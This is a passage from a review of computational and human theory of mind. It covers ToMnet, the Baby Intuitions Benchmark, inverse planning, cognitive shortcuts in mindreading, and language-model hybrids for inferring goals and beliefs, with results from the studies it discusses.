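*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) described ToMnet, the best-known early attempt to learn a whole theory of mind this way. ToMnet has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing its character, a forerunner of the learned user profiles in some later assistants. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

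In one experiment, simulated agents moved around small mazes that each contained four objects. Every agent had its own reward for each object and received a small penalty for each step. After ToMnet had observed an agent in a single maze, it could predict which object that agent would go for in a new one.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalised movement for a fifth of the agents, which usually took whatever was closest. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had gone a long way for an object would do so again, but its prediction was less confident if the agent had only taken the nearest object. People make the same distinction when they use effort as evidence of desire, but here a network learned it from examples.

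Training ToMnet required little labelling, because most of its targets were later events in the simulation, such as the agent's next move or the object it would reach. ToMnet could predict that an agent would return to where it had last seen an object, even if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it. But to output explicit predictions of agents' beliefs, it needed training examples of what the agents believed, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this method would scale to the real world.

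### A test designed for babies and machines

ToMnet's test mazes came from the same generator as its training mazes. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses test examples that differ from the training examples. Each test item starts with eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, for example always going to the same one of two objects. Two endings follow, one expected and one unexpected. A network passes the item if its largest prediction error is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50%.

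The benchmark provides 28,000 training items, all with expected endings and all simpler than the test items. In training, for instance, an agent chooses between two objects next to it, or crosses the grid to reach a single object. The test requires both skills at once, because the agent has to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-olds the same kinds of videos over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment, and compared the infants with three networks based on ToMnet. Two more networks came later that year. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals,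 Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, which represents each frame as a graph, as SocialGNN does.

The table gives each system's percentage of correct answers, with one of the original three networks for comparison. The infant column shows whether infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending.

| What the observer should expect | Video network, 2021 | Transformer | IRENE | Inverse planner | Infants |
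|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants an object, not a place | 48 | 81 | 49 | 99.7 | Yes |
| A new agent may want something else | 50 | 49 | 75 | 99.2 | No |
| An agent may switch if its object is blocked | 74 | 86 | 86 | 99.7 | No |
| An efficient agent stays efficient | 99 | 98 | 98 | 95 | Yes |
| An inefficient agent may stay inefficient | 50 | 34 | 86 | 97 | No |
| An agent fetches a key only if it needs one | 80 | 85 | 72 | 98.5 | No |

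No network did well on everything. IRENE was the best at linking a preference to a particular agent, but did no better than chance at recognising that an agent would follow its preferred object to a new place. All the networks handled efficient movement well. That is probably the easiest pattern to learn, since agents moved efficiently in all the training videos.

Failure is harder to define on these tasks because the infants showed clear expectations on only two of the six. The key may have confused them, or they may have taken the new layouts for different places. On the task with an inefficient agent, Hein and Diepold point out that the transformer's low score is closer to what infants do, since infants tend to expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new setting. Stojnić and colleagues found that a dummy model with no expectations resembled the infants more closely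 than any of their three networks did. That result counts against the networks, but it also reflects how often the infants had no clear expectation.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes the inverse planner. From the eight opening videos, the planner estimates how likely each agent is to choose each object and how efficiently the agent moves (β). An agent that wandered in all eight videos gets a low β, so another detour is unsurprising. The model needed no training to make these inferences.

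However, the model's near-perfect scores are not directly comparable with the networks' scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of the grid world by hand and gave the model the exact position of everything in it. They also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples that resembled the test items, so Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison.

These networks were small (the transformer had about 770,000 parameters), and they learned about agents only from the benchmark's own training videos. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about what the far larger models of 2026 can do, but their mistakes are clear examples of how recognition can go wrong.

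### When the training examples don't match

A recogniser learns the posterior for the setting that produced its training examples. Suppose we use the network trained on the friend's kitchen in a household where 90% of evening trips are for tea. When someone there opens the fridge first, Bayes' rule gives tea a probability of 0.72, but the network still gives a snack a probability of 0.7. A designer who knows how common each goal is in the new household can correct this by simply rescaling the network's probabilities.

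A change of layout is harder to correct. If the household keeps its teabags in the fridge, nearly everyone who wants tea will open the fridge first. An inverse planner given the new layout can predict this. The network may never have seen a kitchen like this one, and its training did not constrain its output there. ToMnet had a similar problem with unfamiliar agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained copies of it on different "species" of simulated agent, some very predictable and some nearly random, and each copy made better predictions about the species it had trained on.

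Even from suitable examples, networks can also learn the wrong rule, because training reinforces any cue that helps predict the outcome. In about 70% of trials on the preference test, two of Gandhi and colleagues' networks predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. A third network learned that agents prefer a place, because the preferred object had always been in roughly the same spot in the opening videos.

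Hein and Diepold found subtler examples in their transformer, which scored 85% on the task with the key but seemed to have a poor grasp of what keys are for. In the training videos, an agent starts out trapped behind a green barrier with the key right beside it. The transformer had apparently learned that the agent's first step lands on the key. It at least partly predicted this in 47% of test cases, even though the key was usually far away in those cases. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish by the end of the video when nobody had used the key.

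More varied training helps. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on a mixture of species, it learned to identify which kind of agent it was watching and adjusted its predictions. IRENE performed best only when trained on all four types of training task. Bortoletto and colleagues also found that training on one type did not always help with the similar test, while training on an unrelated type sometimes did. This makes it hard for a designer to know in advance which examples are missing.

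Inverse planning has its own weakness in unfamiliar settings, because somebody has to describe the setting first. Malik and Isik also tested SocialGNN on YouTube clips of people looking at each other and at objects, where it performed well above chance but far below humans. They couldn't test SIMPLE on these clips, because it needs a simulator of the scene and cannot work from ordinary video.

### Using recognition to decide what to check

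A recogniser can also propose goals for a planner to check, as in Block Words. SIMPLE already does this, using a trained visual model to shortlist hypotheses before it simulates any of them, so its success on new layouts is partly due to recognition.

Malik and colleagues suggest that the output of fast visual processing could serve as the prior for inverse planning. Taken literally, this would count the same evidence twice. In the kitchen example, after the fridge is opened, the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.7 to the goal of getting a snack. If a planner uses that as its prior and then multiplies by the likelihood of opening the fridge, the probability rises to 0.89 without any new evidence. The planner can avoid this by using the recogniser only to choose which goals to check, and taking their prior probabilities from another source.

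Checking still can't recover a goal that the recogniser left off the shortlist. The recogniser is most likely to leave out the right goal when the kitchen is unfamiliar or the person is unusual, which is also when checking matters most. One safeguard is to reserve a few places on the shortlist for goals drawn from the prior, regardless of the observed behaviour. This requires some extra planning each time, but goals the recogniser would have missed may then be checked.

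## Shortcuts that leave out parts of the other mind

A trained recogniser avoids planning during an inference because its designer did the planning beforehand. Observers can also save computation by using a simpler model of the person they are watching. The full model of the hungry student combined his beliefs, his desires and the routes open to him. If he had walked straight to a truck in plain view, most of that computation would not have changed the conclusion.

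### Ignoring beliefs

An observer can simplify goal inference by assuming that the other person shares the observer's beliefs. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) illustrates this with mazes in which a walker heads for one of four coloured exits. If she may not know which colour is where, she could believe in any of 24 arrangements, and she may or may not know where the walls are. The observer then has to consider 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 combinations of goal and belief. If the observer assumes she knows everything the observer knows, only the four goals are left.

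*Belief Neglect*, by Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman, tested whether people take this shortcut. Participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict the agents' behaviour without considering them. This seemed to be their default, since they became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required inferring them. Participants in the food-truck experiment had to rate the student's beliefs, so they could hardly ignore them. Their ratings show what people can infer when asked, which may be more than they usually infer.

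People are also selective about which beliefs they attribute. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) reports that the best single predictor of which ones they attributed was how much a belief influenced what the agent did.

Ignoring another person's beliefs leads to errors when that person has missed a change. Suppose that while your friend was out, you moved the teabags to another cupboard and put crackers in their place. She comes home and opens the old cupboard. If you ignore her belief that the teabags are still there, you will conclude that she wants crackers.

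### Tracking only what the other person knows

A less drastic shortcut is to track which facts the other person knows. The observer stores each fact once, in her own picture of the world, and tags it for whether the other person knows it too. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, call this factive mindreading, because people can only know things that are true. This method can represent ignorance but not a false belief, which would require a second, conflicting version of the fact.

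Psychologists usually test for an understanding of false beliefs with a story. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look, children under four typically say the box.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies didn't program any observer to be factive. They calculated the best strategy for observers with different amounts of capacity in a simple game:

1. An item goes into one of N boxes at random. The actor sees this with probability Pr(A).
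2. With probability Pr(D), the item then moves to a randomly chosen box, which may be the same one. The actor never sees this.
3. The actor chooses a box, hoping to find the item. The observer, who has seen everything, predicts the choice.

The observer's data, X, are whether the actor saw the item go in, whether it moved later, and which box it was in first. She compresses these into a summary, Z. She then predicts the actor's choice, Y, from Z and the item's present location, S. The best summary is the one that solves this problem:

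maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I(X; Z), the mutual information between the data and the summary, measures how much of the data the summary preserves. The limit C is the observer's capacity. I(Y; Z | S) measures how much the summary improves the prediction for someone who already knows where the item is. The location S uses none of this capacity, because the observer would keep track of the item for her own purposes anyway. Mathematicians call this kind of problem an information bottleneck.

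The main example had three boxes, with Pr(A) = 0.2 and Pr(D) = 0.05. Recording whether the actor knows the item's location takes about 0.70 bits per round. Recording which box she believes it is in, or that she has no idea, takes about 1.04 bits. With ten boxes, the second figure rises to 1.39 bits while the first stays the same. But the extra detail is useful only when the item has moved after the actor saw it, which happens in one round in a hundred.

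Quillien and Taylor-Davies compared three simulated observers in four situations:

| What the actor has | Observer with no capacity | Limited observer | High-capacity observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Leans towards the real location | Real location | Real location |
| A false belief | Leans towards the real location | Nearly even between boxes | Where the actor last saw the item |
| No information | Leans towards the real location | Any box | Any box |
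| A belief that is true by luck | Leans towards the real location | Any box | Real location |

In the last situation, the item leaves its box and returns without the actor seeing. The limited observer drops the tag that marks the actor as knowing where the item is, and nothing afterwards restores it. She therefore does worse than the observer with no capacity at all. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail here, although they succeed in closely matched situations where the other individual actually knows the item's location.

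Young children fit the model less well. They expect Sally to look where the ball really is, while the model's limited observer treats the boxes as about equally likely, with only a slight bias toward the ball's real location. Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that this bias is probably too small to account for the children's answers. So the model can explain why false beliefs are harder to handle than knowledge or ignorance, but not why children make this particular mistake.

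The result also depends on how often actors have false beliefs. When actors usually saw the item go in and it often moved afterwards, the best strategy was to represent their beliefs in full. Factive mindreading also did not emerge when the observer was penalized for tracking the item's location. High-capacity observers often combined the two strategies, recording what the actor believed only when knowledge alone would give the wrong prediction. Adults may do something similar, since they can say what someone knows at least as fast as they can say what that person believes.

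In this game the actor always wants the item, so the observer never has to infer a goal. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest studying goal inference next, but we don't yet know whether the same strategies would emerge there.

### Assuming habit instead of planning

Observers can also leave out the other person's planning. Someone who has walked home the same way for years will probably do so tonight, and an observer can predict this just by remembering what she did before. The prediction will be wrong if her situation changes and she notices.

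Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested when people expect others to act out of habit. In their first experiment, 264 adults watched an agent take the shortest route between home and work either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94% predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% still did. Gershman and colleagues compare this with virtual maze studies, in which most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. Observers therefore seem to overestimate how much others plan, at least in navigation.

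In two follow-up experiments, participants imagined up to 100 days of commuting. When the question mentioned habits, the predicted chance of sticking to the old route rose with repetition and levelled off at around 50%. When it didn't, repetition had no reliable effect on their predictions. People evidently know that repetition builds habits but don't always think of it.

Participants thought of it more readily in a story about a doorknob. A man starts a new job and learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise. It was 41 if they turned counter-clockwise, which means people leaned slightly towards expecting him to jam the door even though he knew how to avoid it.

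Knowing his habits also changed what people concluded about his goal. Other participants learned that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague inside. When told that his doorknobs at home turned that way, 32 of 41 attributed the turn to habit and only one thought it was deliberate. When told that they turned the other way, 27 called it an accident and five thought it was deliberate. An observer who ignored habits would have to attribute the turn to an odd goal or to noise.

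### Using oneself as the model

According to simulation theory, people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position and seeing what they would do. The observer then needs no separate theory of how people plan, because she can use her own planning to predict what the other person will do. She still has to adjust for how the other person differs from her. People often seem to start from their own view and adjust too little, which psychologists call egocentric anchoring.

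In *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022) showed 60 people an agent searching a maze for a book it couldn't see. Some participants saw the book's location throughout, some saw it only at the start, and some never saw it. Those who had seen it tended to predict the agent would turn towards it, but with 20 people in each group the difference wasn't statistically reliable (p = 0.101). The groups' explanations differed more clearly (p = 0.004). People who had seen the book mostly reasoned from their own point of view, and the others mostly from the agent's.

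Another person's belief can also affect the observer's own behaviour. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues, in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, had participants watch as an object was buried in a sandbox and then moved. In the first two of three studies, participants who searched for the object themselves were biased towards the old spot if another person wrongly believed it was still there, but not if that person knew about the move. Simulation theory predicts this bias if people who adopt someone else's belief don't keep it fully separate from their own.

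Baker and colleagues had suggested testing whether the way observers plan predicts how they interpret others. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) came close to doing this in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, using Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of which had no solution. They then saw the same maps with two possible goals and judged which one another player was pursuing. A model that took its likelihoods from the participants' own attempts predicted these judgements well, but likelihoods from a planning program did about as well or better. The researchers also pooled everyone's attempts, so the result doesn't show that individuals used their own way of planning to interpret the other player.

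Whether people should project their own preferences depends on what else they know. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee but has no idea how common this is, so every proportion from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. If she treats herself as one person drawn at random, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next person also prefers tea, so projection is clearly better than tossing a coin. But if she has also seen 20 other people choose, and only five took tea, her estimate would be 27% without counting herself and 30% counting herself, so her own taste should hardly matter.

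Projection is therefore most useful with strangers, about whom the observer knows little, and with people known to be similar to the observer. It becomes an error when the observer gives it more weight than better evidence, as the 14-month-olds did when they offered crackers to an experimenter who had just shown disgust at crackers.

### Reading hesitation

Observers can also use a pause as evidence without working out what the other person was thinking about. In another version of the doorknob story, the man either turned the knob at once or hesitated first. If he was used to turning knobs the wrong way for this door, the average prediction was 33 when he acted at once and 64 when he hesitated. People apparently took hesitation as a sign that he was planning and would remember the warning.

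Zhang and colleagues varied both the direction of a player's move and how long the player thought first. In some puzzles, one goal was easy, the other was hard or impossible, and the move was consistent with both. Before seeing any moves, people gave the easy goal an average probability of 0.69. This rose to 0.86 when the player moved after a short pause, but only to 0.75 after a long one.

The direction of a move mattered much more than the length of the pause. In puzzles where the direction did distinguish the goals, average confidence in one goal was 0.81 after a move towards it and 0.24 after a move away. Changing the direction changed the odds by a factor of about 13, compared with about two for changing the length of the pause.

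In a third set of puzzles, one goal could be reached by two good routes and the other by only one. People's confidence in the goal with one route was almost the same after a short pause (0.58) as after a long one (0.56), even though a long pause might mean that the player was choosing between the two routes. This seems sensible, because participants themselves had paused only slightly longer when there were two routes (6.8 seconds, compared with 5.9). Across all the puzzles, adding timing to the model didn't improve its fit to people's judgements, although it did help when one goal was easy.

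Pauses are useful for inferring goals mainly when actions reveal little and the possible goals differ a lot in difficulty. People also pause for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call, which can lead to wrong inferences.

### Deciding when to think harder

Each of these shortcuts saves effort only if the observer can tell when to stop using it. Pöppel and Kopp proposed using surprise as the signal to stop. They collected 687 paths from people who each steered a figure through three kinds of maze. In one kind, people could see everything they needed. In another, they didn't know which exit was which colour, and in the third, they could see only the walls near them.

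Their switching model starts by assuming that the walker knows everything the observer knows. After each step it adds −log P(action) to a running total, so improbable steps add the most. When the total passes 20, the model checks which of three simple models best explains the whole path so far and continues with that one. It then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant rechecking.

The next table shows the average total surprise for each model, where lower is better, and the average computing time per path.

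| Model of the walker | Everything visible | Exit colours hidden | Walls hidden | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 ms |
| May not know the exits | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 ms |
| Doesn't know the walls | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 1.4 ms |
| Full model | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 ms |
| Switching model | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 ms |

The switching model was nearly 13 times as fast as the full model and predicted the paths at least as well. The full model did badly when everything was visible because it allowed for many beliefs the walker couldn't have had, which made its predictions vague.

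The comparison somewhat overstates how well the switching model does. Its final score is that of whichever simple model it ends up with, so it gets credit in hindsight for some steps it misjudged at the time. In one example it didn't switch until step 34. Simple surprise is also a crude signal. A walker with two equally good moves at every step adds 0.69 to the total each time, which triggers a recheck after 29 steps even if the walker does nothing odd. Pöppel and Kopp tried a second measure that counts only moves less likely than the best one, and the switching model still came out ahead.

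People's readiness to think harder also depends on what has worked for them before. In the experiments in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, some participants reasoned about what a learner knew, while others used simpler rules. As Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, the learner collects rewards while moving down a network of points but doesn't know all the links. The teacher sees one route and can reveal one link.

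A teacher who mentalises uses the learner's route to infer which links the learner doesn't know, then reveals the one that would most improve the learner's next route. With 16 links, there are up to 65,536 sets of links the learner might know. A simpler rule is to reveal the link whose two ends have the highest total reward, which takes 16 additions.

People who had practised on networks where the simple rule gave the right answer relied on it more, and later did worse on networks where it was misleading. People taught better when the researchers asked them during practice to mark three links the learner might not know, and the improvement lasted after the researchers stopped asking. Like the training in the belief-neglect experiments, this suggests that people can think about what others know but often need a reason to do it.

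Roth and Marsella (2026), in *Theory of mind on demand*, propose that people build a model of someone's mind only when they need one. They asked 40 people about the beliefs, goals and habits of people such as their mother and a typical bus driver. Even answers about strangers could be specific. One participant wrote that a bus driver would prefer day shifts because evening passengers can be difficult. Roth and Marsella suggest that people fill gaps from what they know about social roles and about humans in general. Their study was meant to generate this hypothesis, not to test it.

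### One system or two

Apperly and Butterfill explain the mixture of fast and slow reasoning by proposing two systems. An efficient system works quickly with a simplified model of the mind. It might record where someone last encountered an object, but not how the person thinks of it. A flexible system can handle beliefs in full but needs memory and attention. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that having two systems would explain why children's expectations about false beliefs are inconsistent and why adults track beliefs automatically only some of the time.

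The evidence for automatic tracking is disputed. In 2010, Kovács, Téglás and Endress reported that another agent's belief influenced adults' reactions even when it was irrelevant to the task. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* traced the critical results to the timing of an attention check. Other experiments have found signs of automatic tracking without attention checks, so this objection doesn't apply to all the evidence. But in the large multi-laboratory study, toddlers didn't look differently depending on what the agent knew, which also counts against the idea that such tracking is robust early in life.

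Quillien and Taylor-Davies' results suggest that a single system might be enough, if it represents beliefs only when it has spare capacity. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that people handle simple cases quickly and make more mistakes about false beliefs when they are busy.

### What an assistant can copy

An assistant can readily copy the practice of starting with a simple model and doing more work when the user does something surprising, but it may need a different trigger from people. Harootonian and colleagues gave the teaching task to language models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Most taught well, and full mentalising best described most models' choices. The models also marked the unknown links sensibly when asked. But unlike people, they didn't reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. So a designer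 should measure whether a prompt to "think about what the user knows" improves the help, not just whether the model follows it.

Tracking shared knowledge is riskier for an assistant, because it relies on both parties seeing much the same world. A coding assistant may have read 40 files that the user has never opened, and may have changed some of them while the user was in a meeting. This is like a box game in which the item moves often and the assistant is the one moving it. The user's false beliefs are then common enough to be worth representing. Unlike a human observer, though, the assistant can keep an exact record of what it changed and what it has shown the user.

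Habits should be easier for an assistant to account for. If a user lets it keep a history, it can count how often she has used a command, and it needn't share people's reluctance to expect habits from others. If she types a command's old name the day after the change, she probably wants what that name used to do.

The assistant's own mind is the worst starting point for inferring a user's goals. People who project their own goals onto others at least share human bodies, senses and needs with them. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes an artificial system that learned to interpret others by observing itself. Learning to predict beliefs also improved its predictions of intentions. That approach depends on the observer and the observed person behaving alike. An assistant that can read a long document in seconds has no reason of its own to skip to the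 summary, so it could easily misread a user who does. The tea drinker's preferences were a random draw from the population of drinkers, but the assistant's are not a random draw from the population of users. The assistant would do better to start from what other users have chosen in similar situations, and to drop that assumption quickly once this user chooses differently.

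## Language models as sources of hypotheses and likelihoods

An assistant that starts from what other people have chosen needs a source of that knowledge. In most studies so far, a researcher wrote down the possible goals, the actions and the layout of each maze or kitchen. Language models can now supply much of this information because they have learned from a vast amount of text about what people do and why.

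### Three jobs in one kitchen

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a few words can change what an observer concludes. Suppose you hear that a friend gets hungry around midnight and keeps chocolate on the highest pantry shelf. Later you glimpse someone bumbling around the dark kitchen, and then you see her drag a chair to the pantry.

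A language model could help interpret this by generating possible goals from the text of the story, such as getting the chocolate, a glass of water or a new light bulb, so nobody has to list everything people do in kitchens.

It could also score her action, by estimating how likely she would be to move the chair if she had each goal. An ordinary program can then apply Bayes' rule, as in this table of invented numbers:

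| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of moving the chair | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Light bulb | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that scores its human partner's actions with a language model instead of a planner. The model predicts what the partner would do under each possible goal, then compares those predictions with what the partner did.

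Finally, the language model could write a model of the situation for a planner to invert. It would list the chair, the shelf and the chocolate, the available actions, and the rule that she can reach the top shelf only from the chair. The planner would then calculate the likelihoods. If moving the chair first adds three moves to fetching water, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 makes that route about 20 times less probable than going straight to the tap. If you learn that she now keeps the chocolate in a drawer, the language model only has to change one line.

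In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested GPT-4o on a variant of the food-truck story in which a diner leaves an open Chinese restaurant to check a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about the diner's tastes and estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis. Combining these estimates using Bayes' rule gave a probability of 48.4% to the ranking that best explains the diner's path (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican). When asked for the final probabilities directly, GPT-4o gave that ranking 1.2%, or 11.9% if it reasoned step by step first. The difference is large, but these figures are averages of only ten runs on a single path.

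### AutoToM

In *AutoToM*, the language model also chooses which mental states to include. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, start with only the last action and the fewest mental variables that could answer the question. The language model suggests a few values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program drops unlikely values, combines the rest, and calculates how useful this small model is:

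U = −H − 0.02 × n

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. n is the number of mental variables, such as goals and beliefs. If U is below −0.693, the program adds whichever variable raises U most. If that doesn't raise U enough, the program also considers the previous action.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only her observation and her belief, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does, so U = −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. When the program adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and takes her action into account, the probability rises to 0.97. U rises to −0.195, and the program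 stops.

This is much like the human habit of starting with a simple model and elaborating it when necessary. But the program elaborates its model only when its answer is uncertain, and a confident answer can still be wrong. With three mental variables and two possible answers, the program stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. So if the language model badly overestimates one likelihood, the search can end before the program processes the evidence that would correct the error.

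AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly on average across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. It needed about 11,300 tokens (word fragments) and 30 calls to GPT-4o per question. It saved computation by starting from the last action. On the benchmark with the longest stories, including every action instead took four times as many tokens but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

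### Writing a model for a planner

LIRAS, a system by Ying and colleagues, leaves less of the inference to the language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model that can read images, writes the rules of the environment as a planning program and lists the agent's possible goals and beliefs. It also converts each picture into symbols, one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS, the particle filter for inverse planning, then runs on a PC to infer the agent's mental states.

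Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with people's average judgements in the food-truck study, a study of an astronaut crossing different terrains, and new versions of the gem puzzles. They also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and a version of LIRAS in which Gemini received the finished symbolic model but did the inference itself. The table shows each system's correlation with human judgements.

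| Judgement | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini infers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems: ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |

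The last column is strong evidence that the planner matters, since Gemini did badly even with a complete description of the situation. LIRAS did much better than o3 on the food trucks and reusable keys, but no better on several other tasks.

One puzzle with keys and doors shows why a written model is useful. A player heads for a blue key on the right. If each key opens only one door, people think she most likely wants gem B. Once they learn keys are reusable, they consider gem A equally likely, because the same key now opens both doors on the way to it. LIRAS also came to rate the two gems equally likely, while the other models still rated gem B more likely.

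A model written by hand can still match people's judgements better. Baker and colleagues' model correlated with people's judgements of desire at 0.91, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS, though the two did about equally well on beliefs. LIRAS also had help that it wouldn't have in a real kitchen. The instructions listed every action the agent could take, each scene was a grid, and the system kept generating programs until one ran.

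### A small model that corrects a large one

Scoring actions with a language model is only useful if its likelihoods are good. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, improved them by combining the wide knowledge of a large model with the specialised training of a small one. They trained the small model on 20,000 examples from a household simulator, where the goals are known, and used it to correct the large one:

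corrected likelihood ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

For example, if training raises the small model's probability for "open the cabinet" from 0.1 to 0.3, the system triples the large model's probability for that action before rescaling. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the corrected likelihoods of the person's actions, then picks the hypothesis with the highest product.

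The main test was MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about videos of a person searching an apartment for household objects. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The full system, in which an 8-billion-parameter model corrects a 405-billion-parameter one, scored 81.3%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for people. In a text-only version, the system scored 77.8%, compared with 61.5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini.

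Size alone helped less than training. The untrained large model reached 69.4% as a source of likelihoods, while the trained small one reached 75.7%. The untrained model did worst on questions about a person's goal after her beliefs had changed, with 21.3% correct. That is too far below 50% to come from random error, so the likelihoods must have been systematically higher for the wrong goal. Adding up more of them would only have made the system more confident in that goal.

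Correction with the small model added almost nothing to the running time. When the large model had 70 billion parameters, each question took about 1.4 to 1.55 seconds on powerful data-centre chips, with or without the small model. Training the small model took about eight hours on one such chip.

### Hybrids and language models alone

Much of the early evidence for hybrids came from comparisons with GPT-4o and older models, which often failed when researchers made small changes to familiar stories. In the newest comparison, *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 alone and as part of their hybrid, PIP-ToM. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. It then uses whatever is relevant to each candidate answer to adjust the likelihoods in a Bayesian model.

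The next table shows the percentage of MMToM-QA questions each system answered correctly. The AutoToM figures are for a later version that scored higher than the original.

| System | Beliefs | Goals | All | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 | – |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.0 | 8,000 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 | 7,000 |
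| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 6,400 |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 | – |

GPT-5.4 alone was nearly perfect on beliefs but no better than guessing on goals. In the hybrid, it did slightly better than people on both. The gain was smaller on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about people who help or hinder each other. On its questions about social goals, GPT-4o alone scored 57.0% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 84.7%, and the hybrid raised GPT-5.4's score to 89.0%. Newer language models have therefore closed much of the gap on some kinds of goal, but the first results show that progress on beliefs doesn't guarantee progress on goals.

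The records in PIP-ToM prevent a mistake that people also make. Liao and colleagues moved an object while a character couldn't see it, then asked where the character thought it was. With the records, PIP-ToM was right 99% of the time. Without them, it was right 22% of the time, and every wrong answer was the object's real location.

Adding structure can also make a language model worse. When Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM on two open models with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than the same models alone on two of the three benchmarks. On MuMA-ToM, one model's score fell from 47.8% to 30.1%. AutoToM also used 225,000 to 323,000 tokens per question on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about other people's beliefs. The language models' poor estimates probably left the results uncertain, so AutoToM kept enlarging its model. A hybrid requires many small judgements instead of one, which gives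 a weak language model more chances to make mistakes.

These are all question-answering tests that supply the candidate answers. They mostly measure how well a system chooses between goals, which is easier than generating the right one.

### Persuading someone without working out what they want

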